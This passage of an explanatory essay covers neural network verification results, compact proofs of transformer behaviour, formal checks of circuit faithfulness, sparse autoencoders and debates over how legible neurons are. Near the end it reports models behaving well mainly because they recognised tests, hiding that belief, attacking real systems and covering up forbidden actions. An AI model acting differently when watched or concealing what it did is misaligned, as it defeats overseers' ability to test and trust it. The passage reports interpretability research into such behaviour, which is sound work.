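If *n* ReLUs could be on or off within the input region, there are up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about 10<sup>90</sup> cases, but good bounds eliminate nearly all of them. The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 186 questions about them within a limit of about two minutes each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

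No known method is fast on every network, however, because the problem is NP-hard. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each variable in a puzzle is true (1) or false (0), and a solution must satisfy every clause in a list. The clause "*x*<sub>1</sub> or not *x*<sub>2</sub> or *x*<sub>3</sub>" fails only if *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0, so the neuron ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>) gives 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons for each variable can rule out fractional values, because ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes every clause neuron zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can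 do.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes. ReluSplitter, a tool that supplied another benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its ReLUs can be either on or off, which makes it harder to verify. Deeper networks are also harder to verify, because loose bounds on one layer are used to compute the bounds on the next.

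### What verifiers handled in 2026

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the competition's benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every vector in a box gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct collision advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after a small change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
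| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions were about the tiny sentence classifiers, so this figure is not a good guide to how it performs on larger networks.

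The difficulty depends on more than size. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it, though some concerned a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers and an accuracy of around 60%, but 77 of the 200 questions about them went unanswered. Attention multiplies activations together, so these networks are not piecewise linear. The benchmark's designers had also removed the questions that a basic method could easily prove.

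Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, had to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. The standard-width network classified 57.2% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5% of test images. Across this and five similar networks, 5% of 60,000 verification queries remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

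Verifiers can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, far more than the winner. But this benchmark has almost no counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would also score close to 100%. ACT's perfect score is hard to trust because it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Most verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, although the network runs with rounding. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

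AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Two of the three members of Stony Brook University's other team built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It came second, solving 3,108 questions with no incorrect answers.

### Why robustness is far from honesty

A proof of local robustness covers a small region around one known input. Ideally, a specification would cover every realistic input, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that realistic images usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore use small regions around images they already have, and the proofs don't cover new images outside those regions.

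Honesty is much harder to specify than robustness. Roughly, an honest model never asserts something it believes to be false. To turn this into *P* and *Q*, someone would have to define numerically what a reply asserts and what the model believes, then cover every possible conversation. Robustness requires the output to stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly, whereas an honest answer may have to reverse when someone adds the word "not".

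The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to this problem. Some recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, since EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The benchmark's designers reworded each question in many ways, used a separate trained network to turn each version into a vector, and found the smallest box containing the vectors. The verifier then checks whether the classifier recognises every point in the box as such a question.

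A proof of this would still not cover a rewording that falls outside the box, or mistakes by the network that produces the vectors. Conversely, a counterexample might be a point that no actual sentence produces. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between real objects and their vectors the *embedding gap*. More importantly, the proof would cover only the 4,000-parameter classifier that recognises the question, not the chatbot that writes the reply, so it would not show that the chatbot answers truthfully.

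### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Standard verifiers use a network's weights but no information about the algorithm it learned. Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about the algorithm, and applied 102 proof strategies to each of their 151 networks trained to find the largest of four numbers. The table shows five of the strategies.

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
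|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic: consider three numbers at a time | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: consider two at a time | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2<sup>21</sup> | 28.3% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

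"Cubic" means that the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

The cubic proof relies on the network's structure. Each number *i* in the list has an attention score *s<sub>i</sub>*. For a particular wrong answer *w*, the number also pushes the network towards *w* and away from the right answer by some amount *c<sub>i</sub>*, weighted by its share of the attention. A *direct path* that bypasses the attention head adds an amount *d*, which depends on the last number in the list. The lead of *w* over the right answer is therefore

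lead = Σ (*e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup>/*S*)*c<sub>i</sub>* + *d*, where *S* = Σ *e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup>

Since *S* is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change which answer is ahead:

*S* × lead = Σ *e*<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup>(*c<sub>i</sub>* + *d*)

Each number now contributes a separate term. Suppose we keep the largest number and the last number, and replace all the others with copies of whichever of them has the biggest term. The sum can't get smaller, so if *w* loses on the new list, it also loses on the original.

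It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible arrangements, compared with 16.8 million lists. The order of the numbers has a small effect on the network, so the proof assumes the worst order. The proof also counts a list as correct only if all the simpler lists related to it are correct, so a single failure can rule out many lists that the network gets right. This is one reason the bound falls to 95.3%.

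A sub-cubic proof can't even go through every combination of three numbers. It has to bound different parts of the network separately, and the worst case for one part may be incompatible with the worst case for another. The averaging trick reduces this problem. For example, suppose a proof needs the minimum of *f*(*y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where *y* is 0 or 1:

| | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | 10 | 0 |
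| *g* | 0 ± 1, depending on *z* | 10 ± 1, depending on *z* |

The true minimum is 9. Minimising *f* and *g* separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because *f* is smallest when *y* is 1 and *g* is smallest when *y* is 0. If we first move the average of *g* for each *y* into *f*, then *f* becomes 10 for both values of *y*. What remains of *g* is at least −1, so the bound becomes 9.

The trick works because *g* depends mostly on *y*, and choosing the right average requires knowing this. In the networks, the trick raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

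Better explanations also gave better bounds. The matrix of attention scores for all pairs of numbers is almost entirely one simple pattern, in which larger numbers receive more attention. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. Some proofs keep only this pattern and allow for the worst possible effect of the rest. Networks that fitted the pattern more closely tended to have higher bounds when compared using the same type of proof.

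This suggests using proofs to judge explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a case in which two research groups gave conflicting accounts of the same model that each appeared valid. They consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations. A wrong account should make it harder to find a short proof of a tight bound, though a bound might also be loose because nobody has found the right proof yet.

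Gross and colleagues also trained networks on longer lists. The cubic proof guaranteed 94.1% accuracy for lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, and took less than two minutes. Checking every list of twenty would take about 2<sup>70</sup> times as much computation as training GPT-3. These networks had more possible inputs but were otherwise as simple as before, with a single attention head and no ReLU layer. Gross and colleagues planned to move next to a one-layer transformer with a ReLU layer, trained on modular addition.

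### How small errors make a bound useless

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Simplifying the final product to its main pattern works well, but computing the full product takes time. To save time, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the proof had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

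If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 100, but a proof without information about the signs must allow for 10,000. Multiplying matrices can make the difference larger, since each matrix may amplify the errors from the one before.

Worst-case guarantees for a random codebook are weak for the same reason, but probability theory can prove that the noise almost always cancels. Trained weights aren't independent random draws, so that proof doesn't apply to them. The errors in a trained network may cancel just as well, but someone has to find out why before using the cancellation in a proof.

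Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability tools would not be enough to produce short worst-case proofs for deep networks. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

A less ambitious goal is to prove that a circuit behaves like the network it comes from. Researchers usually look for a circuit by removing components and testing whether the output stays about the same on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to check this for every input in a region.

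They build a larger network that contains the original and a copy of the circuit side by side. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. Both halves receive the same input, and the specification limits the difference between their outputs:

|*f<sub>C</sub>*(*z*) − *f<sub>G</sub>*(*z*)| ≤ *δ* for every *z* within *ε* of a given image

Here *f<sub>C</sub>* is the circuit's score for the correct class and *f<sub>G</sub>* is the full network's. The pair is an ordinary network with an ordinary specification, so α,β-CROWN can check it. The search starts with the full network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each if the verifier can prove the rest still meets the specification.

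Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using samples. Three of their networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the others. A filter applies the same weights across the whole image. Each circuit had to work for regions around three images.

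| Network | Components | Average circuit from samples | Sample-based circuits that hold throughout the regions | Average circuit with a proof | Average time with and without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s, 0.3 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s, 0.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s, 0.2 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s, 0.01 s |

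All the circuits with a proof hold throughout their regions, because the search removes a component only when it has a proof. Most of the sample-based circuits don't hold throughout, even though the proved circuits are only slightly larger. This is good evidence that a circuit can seem faithful when tested on a few inputs but not be. Finding a circuit with a proof takes much longer, about 50 minutes for each CIFAR-10 circuit instead of a fraction of a second.

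The regions are small, however, and larger ones need larger circuits, which explain very little once they include nearly the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues increased *ε* for MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.7 out of 31 neurons. For TaxiNet, when they doubled *ε* to 0.01, the average circuit grew to 7.9 out of 8 filters.

The proofs also allow the scores to differ by up to *δ*, which was 2 for MNIST and may be enough to change the answer. In another test, the circuit had to preserve at least half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up. The proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons in that test, and the sample-based circuits averaged 5.2. Of the sample-based circuits, 73% held throughout their regions.

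Fixing the removed components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since the network may never produce those values. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee that the circuit stays close to the original network on the chosen images when the removed components take any combination of values that an input in the region could produce. To check this, the verifier runs the full network on a second input and copies those components' values into the circuit.

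Circuits found by setting the removed components to zero passed this test 38% to 58% of the time, and those found by setting them to average values passed 33% to 63% of the time. Searching with the verifier produced circuits that always passed, but for CIFAR-10 they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find.

### What makes a circuit minimal

People usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that takes two bits, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. It has six components and combines them with exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 otherwise. The components compute

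*v*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> = *v*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>4</sub> = *v*<sub>5</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>6</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0

The two copies of *x*<sub>1</sub> cancel, as do *v*<sub>4</sub> and *v*<sub>5</sub>, so the whole network computes *x*<sub>2</sub>. All the circuits below do too.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
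|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>3</sub>, *v*<sub>4</sub>, *v*<sub>5</sub> |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>3</sub> |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>4</sub> |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | *v*<sub>1</sub> |

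The locally minimal circuit contains two useless components. Removing either *v*<sub>2</sub> or *v*<sub>3</sub> alone breaks it, but removing both leaves *v*<sub>1</sub>, which works. Nothing can be removed from the subset-minimal circuit, but it computes *x*<sub>2</sub> indirectly and is twice the size of the smallest circuit. Two faithful circuits with no unnecessary parts can therefore suggest different explanations of the network.

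For a network with *n* components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log *n* checks. Finding a locally minimal one can take about *n*² checks, because removing one component may make another removable. If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a single pass of *n* checks is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a working circuit under three conditions: the circuit has both of their guarantees, the region for the removed components includes the input region, and any values that two groups of components can have separately can also occur together. The last condition is hard to meet because all the components respond to the same input, so their values usually depend on each other.

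The search for the smallest circuit finds groups of components such that any working circuit must include at least one member of each group. The smallest set that meets this requirement gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In a test on 50 MNIST images, using groups of up to three neurons, some circuits from the one-pass search matched this limit, which proves that they were as small as possible under the same conditions.

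### Where a trained network can have a strong guarantee

A proof about a trained network can cover everything the network will encounter if the network has few inputs and engineers can write down what they want it to do. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains networks that certify the safety of control systems described by two to six numbers. The specification covers every state within fixed limits rather than small regions around examples. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Within those limits, the proofs give the same kind of worst-case guarantee for trained networks as the argument about the six hand-composed neurons.

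This becomes much harder with images or text. The 138-million-parameter image classifier is thousands of times smaller than a language model with a trillion parameters, and the proofs about it cover only limited changes to 18 images. Gross and colleagues proved results about all inputs to the transformers they studied, but the version for lists of four has only about 8,300 weights. Faster verifiers could extend both kinds of proof to larger networks, but they would not supply the specification of honesty needed for a proof about a language model's honesty.

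## How completely can the circuits of a trained network be read?

Gross and colleagues could write short proofs because they had worked out what their networks' weights do. Those networks had one attention head and a few thousand weights. Language models have billions of weights, and researchers have explained only pieces of them, usually as circuits. The conclusions we can draw from such a partial explanation depend on how accurately it describes the network and how much it leaves out.

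### Finding a circuit and scoring it

To find a circuit, researchers choose a narrow behaviour and a number that measures it. For example, a model that writes Python code must close each string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The measure could be the *margin*, the model's score for the right mark minus its score for the wrong one.

Researchers then replace one component's activation, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure how much the margin changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many texts (*mean ablation*), or its activation on a different input (*activation patching*). Suppose the model is reading a string that opened with a double mark, and researchers patch in a neuron's activation from a string that opened with a single mark. If the model then closes the string with a single mark, the neuron carries information about which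 mark to use.

Testing components one at a time is slow in a large network. A common shortcut uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the margin changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (replacement − original activation) × gradient

A few runs give this estimate for every component, but it assumes that the margin responds linearly. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an estimate of this kind to rank components, then test the highest-ranked ones as a group. The group is *sufficient* if the behaviour persists when they fix every component outside it at that component's average, and *necessary* if the behaviour degrades when they fix only the group this way.

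A typical faithfulness score puts the result of the sufficiency test on a scale from 0 to 1:

faithfulness = (*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>full</sub> is the whole network's average margin, *m*<sub>circuit</sub> is the margin with only the circuit working, and *m*<sub>none</sub> is the margin with every component fixed. If these are 5, 4.5 and 0, the score is 0.9.

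A high score can be misleading because it compares averages. If the full network's margin is always 5, a circuit with a margin of 9 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half gets a perfect score. Replacement values matter too. Hadad and colleagues found that a circuit that works with the removed components set to zero often fails when they take other values.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

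A circuit is useful as an explanation only if its components have functions that people can understand. Many neurons don't seem to. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

*Superposition* is the proposal that networks store more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature a direction across several neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, store three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

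A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. So the network can store three features in two neurons without errors if they appear one at a time. If A and B appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as 0.5, half their proper strength. This interference is similar to that in a VSA bundle and does little harm if the features rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so anyone studying it alone would find it confusing.

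A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It has many more units than the activation vector *x* has entries, and computes

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*

The first term makes the reconstruction *x̂* accurate, and the second keeps most of the units at zero for any given input. Ideally, each unit stands for one feature, and researchers can look for circuits made of these units instead of neurons. But these circuits are part of an approximate copy of the model, because *x̂* never quite equals *x*.

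### Many circuits for one behaviour

Suppose two neurons both detect which quotation mark opened a string, and the output uses whichever activation is stronger. Either neuron alone is a sufficient circuit. Removing only one has no effect, so neither would seem to matter if they were tested separately. If a behaviour depends on ten such pairs, it has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, smallest circuits, all equally faithful.

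Trained networks have a similar property called *self-repair*, in which other components compensate when researchers remove one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists self-repair among the obstacles to a full account because it keeps experiments from cleanly identifying causes. Equally faithful circuits can also work in different ways. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, one circuit copied a bit directly, while another recovered it using exclusive-or.

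Finding a smallest circuit is also hard. To see why, suppose every neuron in a network's first layer outputs 1. Each neuron in the second layer takes input from some group of these neurons and computes ReLU(1 − *s*), where *s* is the sum of the group's outputs. The result is 0 as long as at least one neuron in the group still outputs 1, and 1 if researchers have set them all to zero. The network's output is the sum of the second layer's outputs, so it is 0 when the network is intact.

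The smallest set of first-layer neurons that keeps the output at 0 is the smallest set with at least one member from every group. Finding this set is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method finds smallest circuits quickly in every network. With 100 neurons, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets to try.

This worst-case result doesn't show that the circuits people care about are this hard to find. Quick searches often find small circuits that work, but they usually can't show that no smaller circuit would work or that the one they found is the only one.

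### What an explanation leaves out

The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text when one layer's activations are replaced with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually became about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The loss could be greater for a circuit that spans several layers, because it needs several autoencoders.

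Papers often reported a much more favourable number, the share of the loss recovered. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, deleting the layer's activations raises it to 10, and using the autoencoder's version gives 2.4. The autoencoder has then recovered 95% of the increase. But getting a model from 2.4 to 2.0 may take a great deal of extra training. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that this measure gives "misleadingly big numbers".

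The DeepMind team wrote in December 2025 that methods of this kind have significant approximation error "which shows no signs of going away". The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected a classifier built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a particular person or place.

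### Training a network to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to keep concepts from spreading across many neurons during training. Limiting each neuron to a few connections makes such spreading harder. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

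They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, an optimisation procedure searched for the fewest *nodes* that could keep the loss to 0.15 while every other node was fixed at its average value. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers pass information. With the standard measure of loss, 0.15 means giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. These circuits therefore reproduce the behaviour well but imperfectly, and more accurate ones need more connections.

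Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with a comparable loss on the training data. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the nodes in a sparse model's circuit, performance on the task dropped severely, which showed that the circuit was necessary for the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

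Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects each open bracket, averages the detections over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 10 tokens (the units of text a model reads) give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

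The explanation correctly predicted a failure on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence for it. A short label can be misleading. For example, "counts how deeply the list is nested" fits the short examples but leads to the wrong prediction for long ones. Understanding a circuit this thoroughly took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple.

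Sparse models take far more computation to train and use than dense models of the same ability. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of 100 to 1,000 times more. Making sparse models wider improves the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

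They therefore also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one through *bridges*. At each layer, one map turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones and another turns them back. Training penalises errors in these translations. It also adjusts the sparse model so that hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, give nearly the same output as the dense model. The sparse model could then serve as a readable substitute for the dense one. The results are preliminary, and similar outputs on training text don't prove that the two models would behave alike on all inputs.

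Yan and colleagues approximate a weight matrix *W* as the product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which avoids training a second model. Each unit between *A* and *B* depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs. Finding the best *A* and *B* is NP-hard, so they use an approximate method. It reached the same accuracy as rival methods with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits generally had fewer connections. They applied it to one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model. When they replaced all 48 matrices in the attention and neuron layers of the much smaller GPT-2, they also fine-tuned the nonzero entries of the sparse matrices, because the errors from separate replacements can build up.

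### Reading individual weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of weights that hold across all the kinds of text a model trained on. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose roughly 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. A rule might be that the weight matters when the current token is a number between 200 and 300.

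To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25%. The rule could cover at most half of the text, because otherwise the rule "always" would pass. They then repeated the test on new text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
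|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which is more generous than the results of the strictest test.

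Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable short description. Some of these weights hardly affect the model, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights do have a reliable description. Other undescribed weights may follow a rule that the language model failed to find, so the true share of describable weights could be higher. Even a reliable description gives only the situations in which a weight matters, without explaining what the weight contributes there.

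### The case that networks are already legible

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across neurons that detect dogs. They thought the network stored the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

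Cammarata attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to problems with its architecture, made worse by weak tools. When researchers first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition came from a shortage of neurons, the smallest versions should have packed unrelated concepts together. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

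For language models, he explains most apparent polysemanticity as *recursive generalization*, in which the set of inputs that activate a neuron grows by small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps.

A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these is called a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Models and tools have both improved since then, but Cammarata says the share with one job also depends on where the researcher draws the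 line between related jobs and how many weak activations they count.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

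These are good results, especially the last one, since writing new text is a harder test than labelling old examples. But 95% accuracy is less impressive for rare events. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the description is wrong about 5% of the others, it gives about 50 false alarms for each real case. When the second model used descriptions to simulate a removed neuron's strong activations token by token, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

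*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, praises the work but argues that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tested, so explaining familiar text is the easy part. The post suggests trying random gibberish, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Goodfire's commercial interest in its findings is another reason to want other groups to repeat the experiments. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering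 with Goodfire.

Cammarata gives quite convincing evidence that many neurons make more sense than researchers thought, but weaker evidence that people can read whole computations. We can know that one neuron detects cars and another detects wheels without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. The 0.4% result for Pythia-70m suggests that the connections between neurons may be much harder to describe than the neurons themselves, although Pythia-70m is a small, older model and the test was different.

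### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team gives three reasons in its post:

- Models had become far more capable, so researchers could now study questions about deception and similar behaviour directly.
- Progress on the ambitious goal, by the team and by others, had been disappointing.
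- Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models, complex environments, long written reasoning and agents that act over many steps.

The team considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several, to be judged by whether it helps with practical tasks, and does not say it is impossible. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has been blunter. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda says in an excerpt quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he doesn't see a realistic way to understand enough of a model to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

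The post's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers used just two contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

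One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that choosing research by its expected payoff leads people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The two commenters disagree mainly about whether reducing the risks from AI requires a deep theory of intelligence, and neither team's experience settles that.

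In December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team had changed its approach. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but also gives reasons that have more to do with need. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people can learn less from its written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Finally, translating activations into text has turned out to be practical.

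Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method in which one language model turns an activation vector into a written description and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training improves the rebuilt vector but does not explicitly require the description to be true or even readable. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

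### Finding a behaviour and ruling one out

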